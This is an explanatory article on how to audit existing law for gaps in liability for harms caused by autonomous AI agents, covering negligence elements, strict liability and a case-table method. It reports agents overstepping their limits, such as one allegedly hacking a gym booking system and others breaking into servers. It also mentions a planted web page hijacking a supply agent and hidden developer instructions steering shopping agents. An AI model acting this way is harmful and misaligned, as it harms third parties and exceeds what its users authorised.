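# How to Find Where Existing Law Fails to Cover Harms from Autonomous AI Agents

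## AI agents, legal responsibility and four kinds of gap

A coverage audit is a systematic check of whether existing law deals with a given set of harms. Governments, law reform bodies and scholars have begun to run these audits on AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal someone gave them, acting through software tools. An agent can book travel, pay invoices, write and run code or bargain with another agent, and some of what it does will hurt people. Lawyers disagree about how often existing law covers those harms. To follow this debate, readers need to know what agents are, how courts decide who is responsible, and what people mean by a gap in the law.

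### Agents and the people around them

Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, counts a system as an agent if it pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank briefing, treats agency as a matter of degree, increasing with how loosely a user can state the goal, how much the system can do in the world, and how much it changes its approach when circumstances change.

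*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, such as choosing a place, comparing hotels and keeping to the budget, and then makes the bookings in a web browser. The hotel may have its own agent, in which case the two agents negotiate the room and the price with hardly any human involvement.

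When a customer asks an agent to book a holiday, the agent makes nearly all the other choices. If one of those choices does damage, no human made it, and a human may not have seen it before it took effect. A chatbot's bad advice, by contrast, does harm only once a person acts on it. This difference makes a claim against an agent's harm slightly easier in one respect because, as Interface points out, a wrong purchase or a scam call is more tangible than a misleading paragraph. Predictability is the bigger difficulty. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law treats new technology, regards autonomy as the novel feature of AI. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, the Taskforce recognises autonomy by unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and the user's limited power to control the result. All three will cause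 problems for a claimant who has to prove what someone should have foreseen, why the harm happened and who could have stopped it.

Even a simple agent involves several parties. Suppose a travel company offers the holiday agent to its customers. A model developer trained the underlying AI model, and a system provider built the agent by adding instructions, tools and the software that connects them. The travel company is the deployer because it runs the agent in its business, and the customer who gives the agent its task is the user. Anyone else the agent affects, such as a stranger whose reservation it cancels by mistake, is a third party. One firm can fill several of these roles, and more firms can be involved. The Law Commission also includes companies that prepare training data and companies that retrain a model for a special purpose.

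The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the customer, but the agent may also act for its developer. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of recent scholarship in The Regulatory Review, describes how a developer can use instructions the shopper never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them.

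Lawyers also use "agent" in an older sense, for a person with authority to act for someone else and bind them. An AI agent is not an agent in that sense, because the old rules presume that both parties are legally recognised actors with duties to each other.

### How the law assigns responsibility

Claimants and prosecutors can bring cases only against legal persons, meaning humans and organisations such as companies. An AI system is not a legal person, so every case about an agent's conduct must be brought against a human or organisation connected to the agent. Whether that defendant is liable depends on the kind of legal rule.

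Contract law holds people to their agreements. The travel company's terms may settle who bears the cost of a wrong booking, but they generally don't help the stranger whose reservation was cancelled, because the stranger never agreed to them.

The stranger has to turn to tort, the law of civil wrongs, which does not depend on a contract. Its central rule is negligence, and a claimant in negligence has to establish four things:

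1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care.
2. The defendant breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
3. The breach caused the harm: without it, the harm would not have happened.
4. The harm was of a type that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

The Law Commission applies these to the example of a household robot. Its makers have followed every standard and run an enormous number of tests without an injury. One day it hurts an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. The makers' claim that they could not have foreseen this is a poor defence, because the family need only show that injury to an infant is a foreseeable risk of a machine that moves around the same rooms, not that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. Breach is the harder element for the family to prove. If the makers took all reasonable precautions,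 they broke no duty, and the claim fails. The obstacle is then the makers' carefulness, rather than the unpredictability that people often say makes agents unsuited to negligence law.

Legislators can also remove a defence. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The claimant still has to prove duty, breach and causation.

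Strict liability is liability for causing harm without proof of fault, so the claimant doesn't have to prove a breach of duty. Courts usually reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities. Starting in the 1980s, European countries, including the UK, adopted product liability rules that let an injured person claim against the producer of a defective product. An EU directive taking effect in December 2026 will make such claims easier for people harmed by defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

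Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee's. It traditionally requires the wrongdoer to be a legal person, which an AI agent is not. If a human clerk at the travel company carelessly cancels a stranger's room, the company is liable for the clerk's mistake. If an agent makes the same mistake, the stranger may have to show that the company itself was careless. Asking who would be liable if a human had done what the agent did (a human comparison) is a quick way to notice such differences.

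Most crimes and some civil wrongs also have a mental element, meaning that the defendant must have had a particular state of mind, such as intention, knowledge, dishonesty or recklessness. Perjury, for instance, requires a person who knew the statement was false or did not believe it was true. Only a person's state of mind counts, not anything that happened inside the software. To convict a company, prosecutors generally have to find a human whose actions and state of mind the law attributes to the company. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies this requirement as a weak point because when an agent breaks into a computer on its own, there may be no human who intended it.

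All of these rules normally apply after the damage has occurred. Regulation can work earlier, because a legislature can give an authority the power to demand tests, inspect records, impose fines or take a product off the market without waiting for someone to be harmed. The EU has both kinds of law. Under its AI Act, regulators can fine a company that fails to disclose certain AI interactions, but the fine does not compensate the victim. An injured person can claim compensation under the product liability directive, though an award of damages does not give officials the power to stop the next release.

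### Four ways for the law to fall short

"Gap" is a loose word, and two people arguing about whether the law has gaps may have quite different failures in mind.

An *uncertainty gap* exists when a rule may apply to a harm but nobody can say with confidence whether it does. Suppose a shopping agent clicks "accept" on terms that rule out refunds. According to *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, questions such as whether the shopper received notice of the terms and consented to them are not yet settled. A court might eventually find for the shopper, but the uncertainty can do harm in the meantime. The Law Commission warns that legal uncertainty can hinder insurance, which can leave injured people without help.

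A *liability gap* exists when harm occurs but the law holds no person or organisation responsible for it. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. Suppose, going beyond the reported facts, that the user had no idea what the agent would do and that every firm in the chain had taken reasonable care. A hacking charge that depends on intent would fail because nobody intended an intrusion, and a negligence claim would fail because nobody breached a duty. The person who lost the place might get a refund under the gym's terms, but would have no claim against anyone behind the agent.

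The Law Commission says that autonomy can create liability gaps but will not necessarily do so. People already harm one another in ways for which nobody is liable, so a gap is a defect only if the result is unsatisfactory given the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

A *remedy gap* exists when someone is legally responsible for a harm but the victim cannot in practice prove, afford or enforce the claim. Suppose a supplier carelessly gives its agent too much access, and the agent deletes a small shop's customer records. The shop has a good case, but proving it may require an expert to reconstruct what the agent did. The expert's fee could exceed the loss, and the details the expert needs may be trade secrets. The supplier may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award.

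Evidence is sometimes easier to get. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without opening the black box. That works because everyone knows what a red light requires. Norms for careful testing and supervision of AI are still forming, so a court has less to infer from. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets a demanding standard for agents, under which a court should be able to establish from reliable evidence, for every act, whom the agent acted for, what authority it had, and who is liable for any loss. According to the paper, existing technical protocols and legal processes don't provide any of those answers as fast as agents work.

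The last kind is a *prevention gap*, where no authority has the legal power to require safeguards or stop an agent before harm occurs. For example, a company might be about to release an agent that will order supplies for several hundred hospitals, after outside testers have found that a planted web page can make it cancel orders. If no regulator can demand a repair or hold back the release, there is a prevention gap, even if every hospital could later sue and win.

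Reformers who confuse these gaps will choose the wrong remedy. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft US bill that, as Stanciuc describes it, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Such a rule could close the liability gap in the fitness-class example, but by itself it would not give any official the power to delay the hospital agent. Clearing up an uncertainty gap may not help a victim either, because the answer may be that nobody is liable.

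Supporters of liability reply that the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful in advance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026, "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". This argument is largely persuasive when the defendant is a solvent company that could pay the possible damages. The incentive weakens as the damage outgrows the company's assets, and there is no one to deter if an agent has no identifiable owner. A new liability rule does not close a prevention gap, because that gap is a missing power.

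### What the disagreement is about

Many lawyers think existing law copes well with harm from AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the most thorough official-looking statement of that view, though it does not bind courts. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concludes that English law can largely deal with AI harm without a special regime. On this view, contract, negligence, product liability and other areas of law are technology-neutral, meaning that they bind people and companies whatever tools they use. The law has also dealt with long supply chains before. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the foundation of modern negligence law, the person who found a snail in a bottle of ginger beer had a claim against the producer, who was well removed from the sale.

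Herbosch (2025) takes a similar position on tort law in *Liability for AI Agents*. He objects to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and proposes targeted repairs. For example, courts could treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. They already handle comparable causation problems in medical malpractice cases.

The opposing view is that agents break the link between a human decision and the harm. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004, well before today's agents, that learning machines create situations in which the usual ways of holding a manufacturer or operator responsible fail. *Operational Agency* (2026) extends this argument, saying that an AI system's independence hides the human choices behind it, while its lack of personhood keeps it from bearing responsibility itself. Stanciuc reports a starker version from Gabriel Weil, who teaches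 law at the University of Houston. He says an agent might do something for which a human would face prosecution, and current law might hold nobody liable. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps remaining, above all for model developers.

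The broken link between human intent and harm matters most where the law requires a mental element, and much less where carelessness is enough. The typical defendant in negligence, for example, was careless but meant no harm. The Regulatory Review therefore goes too far when it describes tort law as traditionally requiring a clear causal link between human intent and the harmful outcome.

The two camps are also partly talking about different things. The Taskforce addressed only non-deliberate harms under private law, which leaves out criminal liability and the powers of regulators. Weil warns about conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. A lawyer could accept the Taskforce's conclusion and still think there are serious gaps in criminal law, or that no authority can stop a dangerous release. The camps do disagree about how often a chain of careful firms will produce harm that nobody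 has to pay for, and how often victims with good claims will be able to prove them.

Bengio and colleagues write that whether existing liability frameworks can adequately address AI harms "remains uncertain", because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. Companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk, which makes tracing harder, and agents that run with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. Their review describes the state of knowledge across a whole field and does not work through the elements of any offence or tort, so it cannot show that a particular victim would go without a remedy. To show that, one would have to specify the facts of a case (who gave the agent its goal, what it did, who lost what) and look up how the law applies to them.

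## Listing every combination of facts and checking the legal answer to each

A single worked case shows how the law treats one set of facts, but changing any of those facts may change the answer. The most formal kind of coverage audit therefore checks every combination of facts. It comes from *Normative Systems* (1971), by the Argentinian legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, who wanted an exact way to test whether a set of rules is complete.

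### How the method works

The auditor starts with a narrow legal question and the rules that bear on it. Vergara (2015), in *Ciencia jurídica y sistemas normativos*, describes what happens next:

1. The auditor chooses the facts that matter, usually taking them from the rules themselves, and lists the possible answers.
2. Every combination of those facts becomes a separate case.
3. The auditor works out from the rules which answer each case gets.
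4. If the rules are long-winded, the auditor can replace them with fewer, more general rules that lead to the same answers.

A case with no answer is a gap, and a case with conflicting answers is a contradiction.

Alchourrón and Bulygin's own example is a property dispute in which someone in possession of another person's house transfers it to a newcomer. Under the old Argentinian Civil Code, whether the newcomer had to return the house to its owner depended on whether the person who transferred it acted in good faith, whether the newcomer did, and whether the newcomer paid for it. These three yes-or-no facts make eight cases. Navarro (2018), in *The Uncertain Limits of Law*, recounts that two articles of the code required the newcomer to return the house in seven of them but gave no answer for the eighth, in which both people acted in good faith and the newcomer had paid. Two well-known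 lawyers disagreed about that case. Allende thought the newcomer could keep the house, and Molinario thought the owner should get it back.

Alchourrón and Bulygin accepted that another article of the code might settle the eighth case, which the two articles leave open. Similarly, a harm that falls outside a hacking statute may still come under negligence, contract or product liability. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), which deal with turning law into formal logic, stress that rules drawn from court decisions and legal scholarship often fill gaps in the written text. An auditor who reads only statutes will therefore report gaps that judges have already closed.

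### Missing answers and bad answers

Lawyers also say the law has a gap when it has an answer they think is wrong. Rodríguez (1999), in *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa*, retells a German case from 1927 that Alchourrón and Bulygin used. The criminal code punished abortion whatever the reason. A doctor had carried out an abortion to save a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The courts said the code had a gap, filled it by stretching the article on necessity, and acquitted the doctor. Alchourrón and Bulygin thought the code had no gap and made the doctor guilty, because the necessity article covered only danger to the person acting or to a relative. In their view, the courts found that answer unjust because the code made no exception for the danger to the woman's life.

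Alchourrón and Bulygin call a case with no legal answer a *normative gap*. The doctor's case is an *axiological gap* ("to do with values"), in which the law gives an answer, but the answer doesn't depend on a fact that ought to matter. Rodríguez notes that if a legislature weighed every relevant fact and still chose badly, the law has a defect but not a gap.

Legal philosophers disagree about whether a harm for which nobody is liable shows a gap in the law. The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought the law always has an answer, because it permits whatever it does not prohibit. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that this principle depends on what "permits" means. If it means only that no rule prohibits the act, the principle is trivially true and the law can still have gaps. If it means that some rule positively allows the act, the principle is true only in legal systems that contain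 such a rule.

Liability law has something close to a default rule for cases that no other rule covers. A claimant who cannot establish any ground of liability loses, and a defendant whose conduct fits no offence goes free. So when an AI agent does damage and no ground of liability applies, a court can still decide the case by leaving the loss with the victim. Most of the gaps that people find for AI agents are therefore axiological, meaning that the law gives an answer, but people dispute whether that answer leaves out something important.

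### Eight cases for an AI agent

Suppose an agent breaks into a company's server and the company loses money. The table below uses three yes-or-no facts: whether a human intended the break-in, whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and whether some actor (the model developer, system provider, deployer or user) failed to take reasonable care. In every case, anyone who might be liable owed the company a duty of care and caused the harm. The table also assumes that a person who intended the break-in is liable for the damage, even if that type of harm was not foreseeable.

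| Case | Human intended it | Type of harm foreseeable | Someone careless | Ordinary fault rules | Strict liability for foreseeable types of harm | Strict liability for all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Liable (intention) | Liable | Liable |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Liable (intention) | Liable | Liable |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Liable (intention) | Liable | Liable |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Liable (intention) | Liable | Liable |
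| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Liable (negligence) | Liable | Liable |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Nobody | Liable | Liable |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Nobody | Nobody | Liable |
| 8 | No | No | No | Nobody | Nobody | Liable |

Under ordinary fault rules, somebody is liable in five of the eight cases, which are those where a human intended the act, or where the harm was foreseeable and someone was careless. The person who intended the act and the person who was careless may be different people. In case 1, a user may have ordered the break-in while the system provider neglected to test the agent, and the victim could sue both.

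Case 6 has the same pattern as the Law Commission's household robot. In case 7 someone was careless, but about a different danger. Suppose a deployer forgets to set a spending limit, and the agent uses the extra money to rent computers for the break-in. The deployer should have foreseen overspending but perhaps not an attack on a stranger's server. In case 8 nobody was careless and nobody could have foreseen this type of harm.

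A harm can move from one case to another as people learn what agents do. After the hacking incidents of 2026, a deployer will find it harder to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable, so a harm that once belonged in case 7 or 8 may now belong in case 5 or 6.

Strict liability fills some or all of the empty cells, depending on how the legislature writes it. If a firm must pay for foreseeable types of harm even when it was careful, only case 6 is filled. If it must also pay for unforeseeable types, somebody is liable in every case. Real rules often add another condition. Product liability, for example, depends on whether the product was defective, and adding this fact splits the three empty cells into six. The producer would be liable in the three with a harmful defect, and nobody would be liable in the other three. Lawyers would then argue about what counts as a defective agent, which may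 be no easier than arguing about reasonable care.

The table gives some support to the view that existing law copes, because intention and negligence fill five cells without any rule about AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the common law's general-purpose tools are the most powerful means of governing new technology, and that laws written for one technology tend to be brittle and to protect established firms. But the table doesn't show how often each case occurs. If agents mostly cause harm that nobody intended, through firms that took ordinary care, most victims will be in case 6 or 8, which are not among the five.

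### Which empty cells are gaps?

An empty cell does not by itself show a gap, because the law often leaves victims to bear their own losses. In a fault-based system, a careful driver who skids on invisible ice and dents a parked car usually owes the owner nothing. To call case 6, 7 or 8 a gap, an auditor needs a baseline, meaning a view about who would be liable if the law worked properly.

Suppose a company tells an employee to find out a competitor's prices, and the employee hacks the competitor's server. The employee is personally liable and may face prosecution. The employer may also be vicariously liable, if the hacking was closely enough connected with the job. Now suppose an AI agent does the same thing, though no human intended it and every firm involved was careful. Because the agent is not a legal person, it cannot be liable itself, and the company cannot be vicariously liable for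 it. The loss of the employer's liability probably matters more to the victim, since few employees could pay for a large loss.

In Alchourrón and Bulygin's terms, the human comparison is a proposal to add a fourth fact, whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. Adding it splits the three empty cells into six. Existing law has the same answer for all six, but the comparison implies that three of them should have a different one. An auditor who uses only the facts mentioned in existing rules can find missing answers but not facts that the rules omit, so the fourth fact has to come from outside the rules.

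Comparing the agent with an imagined human is better for finding possible gaps than for confirming them. The auditor has to choose which kind of human to imagine. Businesses answer for their employees but generally not for independent contractors, so if the agent resembles a contractor, the company that used it would have escaped liability even if a human had done the work. The auditor also has to give the imagined human a state of mind. An employee who honestly believed that the server was open to the public might lack the intent that a hacking offence requires, and the auditor may not be able to tell from the agent's records which belief to assume. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about trading software, the judges looked instead at what the programmer knew.

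Some harms have no human equivalent. For example, an agent could send a million slightly misleading messages in an afternoon. A person would rarely be liable for sending one, and nobody sends a million by hand. Finding a difference between agents and people also doesn't prove that the law is defective. Personal liability gives employees a reason to behave, but a damages award wouldn't give software one. Perhaps someone else should pay in its place, but the comparison alone doesn't establish that.

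Other baselines give different results. If a carefully made lift drops for no discoverable reason, the maker is not liable in negligence, so an auditor who compares agents with machines will see nothing new in case 6. The Law Commission's test is whether the result is unsatisfactory given the purposes of liability. Compensation is a good reason to fill the cell. Deterrence is a weaker one because the firms had already taken reasonable care, although the prospect of paying might persuade them to release fewer risky agents.

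Asking what the legislature would have wanted may not spare the auditor from choosing a baseline. Rodríguez gives the example of an old law of Bologna that severely punished anyone who shed blood in the streets. The jurist Samuel Pufendorf read it as not covering a surgeon who opened the veins of a person who had collapsed in a fit, and few people would disagree. But Rodríguez warns that claims about what a legislature would have decided are hard to prove, and that lawyers sometimes use them to disguise their own values. Navarro holds that only the legal authorities' own evaluations can separate gaps from matters the law leaves alone. That is a problem for an audit of AI agents, since most of the legislators and judges who made the liability rules never considered agents. An auditor who states the baseline before counting gaps at least lets readers see where value judgments affected the count.

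### Four problems that new technology creates

A less formal classification picks up problems that the eight-case table misses. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, compared the legal trouble that followed railways, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), computers and the internet, and found four recurring problems:

- New conduct may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage it. Railways endangered workers and local communities, for instance, and new technologies have often led governments to create specialist agencies.
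- It may become uncertain how an existing rule applies. Before IVF, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Now these can be two women, so a rule that gives custody to the "mother" is ambiguous.
- A rule may cover too much or too little for its purpose. A ban on vehicles in a park would catch a silent, harmless "bubble car" and miss a noisy "hover car" flying overhead.
- A rule may be obsolete because it rests on a premise that no longer holds.

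Three of these categories match gaps that matter for agents. Uncertainty corresponds to the uncertainty gap, a rule that covers too little can leave a liability gap, and the need for a special law may point to a prevention gap. The limits of vicarious liability can also be criticised as obsolete, because requiring the wrongdoer to be a legal person made sense when only people could carry out delegated tasks that called for judgment. Remedy gaps have no obvious place in the classification, which concerns the content of rules, not the cost of using them.

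The reminder that rules can cover too much is useful because people looking for gaps tend to check only the empty cells. A ban on automated access to a website, written to stop spam, might make a disabled customer liable for using a shopping agent. Bennett Moses also retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Similarly, the lack of a statute about AI agents is not a gap if general rules deal with the harm.

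### Where the method breaks

The choice of facts largely determines how bad the law looks. If duty and causation can vary as well, the table grows from eight cases to 32. Somebody is liable in nine of them and nobody in 23, but in sixteen of those 23 the conduct did not cause the harm. The proportion of cases where nobody is liable therefore means very little. Even the claim that an answer is missing may contain a value judgment. The legal philosopher Ricardo Caracciolo objected that Alchourrón and Bulygin implicitly assume that a legislature which considers certain facts ought to provide for all their combinations. Rodríguez concedes that description and evaluation are hard to separate here, but replies that one can report the absence of a rule without thinking there ought to be one.

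The auditor also has to interpret the rules before filling in the table, and an interpretation can create a gap. Guastini (2006), in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin*, imagines a constitution that lets the president veto "laws". Read literally, this includes laws that amend the constitution. But a lawyer might argue that the veto exists to stop unconstitutional laws, that the content of an amendment cannot be unconstitutional, and that the clause therefore covers only ordinary laws. Under that reading, the constitution has no rule about vetoing amendments. Similarly, if a statute punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without permission, whether the table shows a gap could depend on whether a user who starts an agent accesses every computer the agent reaches.

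Yes-or-no columns also hide the vagueness of their headings. If the user in the fitness-class example had told the agent to get a place "whatever it takes", whether a human intended the hacking would be a matter of degree. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a word such as "vehicle" has a clear core and a doubtful fringe, which a careful drafter can shrink with definitions. But Friedrich Waismann argued that no definition can exclude every future doubt, because something nobody thought of can happen. His example was a finch that spontaneously explodes. Bennett Moses argues that unforeseen technology causes doubt of Waismann's kind, which a legislature cannot remove in advance.

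A complete table would not settle every real dispute. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) discusses two obstacles that Alchourrón and Bulygin identified. A "gap of recognition" arises when a vague word makes it unclear which row a case belongs to, and a "gap of knowledge" arises when the facts are unknown. For example, a victim who cannot find out whether a provider tested its agent cannot tell whether the case belongs in row 5 or row 6, and may lose for that reason even though the law is clear for both rows.

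Every new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows in the table. Suppose an auditor asks separately whether the developer, provider, deployer and user each intended the act, could foresee the harm and took reasonable care. That makes twelve facts and 4,096 cases, or about 340 hours of work at five minutes a case. Some rows can be merged, as the four cases of intention are above, but the auditor has to understand the rules well before knowing which. Vergara writes that Alchourrón and Bulygin recommended small areas of law because an auditor can be thorough only in those. But a neighbouring area of law that the auditor left out to keep the table short may already contain the missing rule.

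## Reviewing legal doctrine one element at a time

The eight-case table assumed that the victim could prove duty and causation. In real cases those are often the points in dispute, and law reform bodies examine them by taking a claim apart:

1. The reviewers split a claim or an offence into its elements, such as duty, breach and causation.
2. They pick a feature of AI that could cause trouble, usually autonomy or opacity (the difficulty of finding out why a system did what it did).
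3. They invent a short example in which that feature affects one element, and argue it from both sides.
4. They record whether the element still works, is doubtful or fails, and whether the result seems unsatisfactory.

The result is a list of weak points rather than a count of gaps. The Law Commission's discussion paper of July 2025 and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 130-page legal statement of July 2026 both review the law of England and Wales in roughly this way. They cover much of the same ground but leave quite different impressions.

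### Who owes the victim a duty of care?

In one of the Law Commission's examples, a healthcare provider hires a contractor to build an AI tool that diagnoses patients. The contractor adapts a developer's general-purpose model, and a specialist firm helps prepare the medical data. The provider probably owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have used the tool exactly as intended. It is much less clear whether the other firms owe the patients a duty. Courts consider how close a defendant was to the victim and how much control it had, and these factors conflict here. The provider can stop using the tool but had little influence over its design, while the data firm has no contact with patients but may have contributed heavily to the tool's mistakes.

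According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks a company that builds a narrow diagnostic tool may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for doctors to spot. It thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because people can use such a model for almost anything. It also thinks a system provider is more likely to have taken on a duty if it sends out safety updates. In theory, this could discourage providers from sending them, but A&O Shearman says that withholding updates would make accidents more likely and might itself breach a duty.

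Model developers will rarely be liable for deliberate misuse either. The Taskforce compares them with a knife manufacturer, which knows that criminals use knives but is not generally liable for stabbings. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, since misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. The Taskforce's account of English law is therefore compatible with Rossini's view that the remaining gaps mostly concern model developers. Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the development and release of these models. But that argument concerns serious risks of physical injury, and many of the losses agents cause are financial.

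English law also imposes no liability in negligence for purely economic harm unless one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other, usually through a contract, as Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* reports from the Taskforce's draft. Suppose a company's buying agent jams a wholesaler's ordering system for a day, and a café that depends on the wholesaler has to close. The café has lost income but no property, and it has no contract with the company, so its claim would probably fail before a court considered whether anyone was careless.

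### Was anyone careless?

The Law Commission approaches breach of duty by asking how far people may rely on AI. Suppose a system diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy, but the doctor disagrees. If such systems are usually better than doctors at reading scans, overruling this one could be a breach. But the system's training data may be biased in a way that thorough testing missed. If the doctor follows the recommendation and the patient suffers, it might seem that everyone acted reasonably, which would put the patient in case 6 or case 8 of the table.

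The Taskforce thinks professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's output are likely to be negligent. This standard suits a lawyer who can look up each citation, but it is harder to apply to agents, because people use them to avoid checking every step. Herbosch argues that where supervision isn't feasible, courts should ask whether it was reasonable to choose the agent and to keep using it.

To decide what is reasonable, he draws on US judge Learned Hand's test, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a human check costs $20,000 a year and removes a 1% annual risk of a $1 million loss. The check prevents an average loss of $10,000 a year, so skipping it is not careless. If the possible loss is $5 million, the average rises to $50,000, and skipping the check is careless. The test is hard to apply to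 a new agent because nobody may know whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

Victims have few options if nobody was careless. The Taskforce says that strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI in physical products but not pure software. In rare cases, an organisation also has a "non-delegable" duty, which it cannot pass on to a contractor. A hospital trust, for example, may have to compensate a patient for a fault in an AI tool it bought, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Otherwise the victim bears the loss or, in the statement's words, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

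### Did the carelessness cause the harm?

The Law Commission points out that if nobody knows why the system acted as it did, it is hard to prove that the harm would not have happened without the breach. The Taskforce replies that courts can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, and that experts can rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards.

Suppose a deployer carelessly left out a safeguard, and its agent broke into a server. Experts could rerun the same task 1,000 times without the safeguard and 1,000 times with it. If the agent breaks in 40 times without the safeguard and 10 times with it, the safeguard seems to prevent 75% of break-ins, so the victim can argue that it would probably have prevented this one. If the agent still breaks in 25 times with the safeguard, the figure is only 37.5%, and the victim would probably lose even though the deployer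 was careless. The experts need the same version of the model for these reruns, and the developer may have withdrawn it.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), people with mesothelioma could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused their cancer. The court held that it was enough that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. But courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury, so for now it would not help a company that lost money or data.

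Courts can also ask whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one with human staff and one that uses an AI system. Both carelessly discharge the same amount of waste, and together they push a river's pollution over a threshold. If there were a third plant, and each discharged 60 units when damage starts at 100, any one of them could truthfully say that the other two would have done the damage anyway. The material contribution test allows a court to hold all three liable.

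A defendant may also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, as a criminal's decision does in the knife example. The Taskforce thinks developers or deployers are still "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

Law firms interpret the statement differently. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce acknowledged courts may find it hard to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless tort law develops. These readings conflict less than they appear to. Freshfields places the "highly likely" passage in the discussion of causation, so the Taskforce probably means that an agent's autonomy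 will not usually defeat a claim, but that the victim must still prove duty and breach.

### How specific must foresight be?

Herbosch thinks scholars exaggerate the problem of foreseeability. As with the household robot, only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, and people who deploy AI know that it makes errors and roughly what those errors can lead to, such as a wrong analysis or a car crash. But he assumes "weak" AI that performs specific tasks, and he concedes that more autonomous systems could make even the category of harm unpredictable. General-purpose agents already fit that assumption poorly, since few people who ask for a place in a fitness class would expect their agent to hack the booking system.

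Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court defines the category of harm. The gym's loss was foreseeable if the category is "harm from a software error", but less obviously so if it is "harm from a break-in", at least for a user who had never heard of agents doing such things. The Law Commission also sees a problem with the broad definition. If everyone expects AI to do unexpected things, every harm may count as foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would then no longer limit liability.

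Strict liability can also depend on foreseeability. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that in the US, product liability covers injuries from foreseeable uses of a defective product, and the rule on abnormally dangerous activities covers foreseeable harms. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, likewise treats foreseeability as a requirement of negligence, product liability and strict liability, and notes that AI companies often say they cannot know how their systems reached a harmful decision. *Insuring emerging risks* also suggests that US courts could plausibly extend employers' vicarious liability to AI agents, which the Taskforce rules out for England.

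A legislature could relax the foreseeability requirement for claimants. If it did so only for negligence, somebody would be liable in case 7 of the table, where someone was careless but the type of harm was unforeseeable. Victims in cases 6 and 8 would still get nothing, because nobody was careless. The reform would compensate more people but probably prevent little extra harm, since firms can't guard against dangers they have no reason to expect.

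### Did anyone have the required state of mind?

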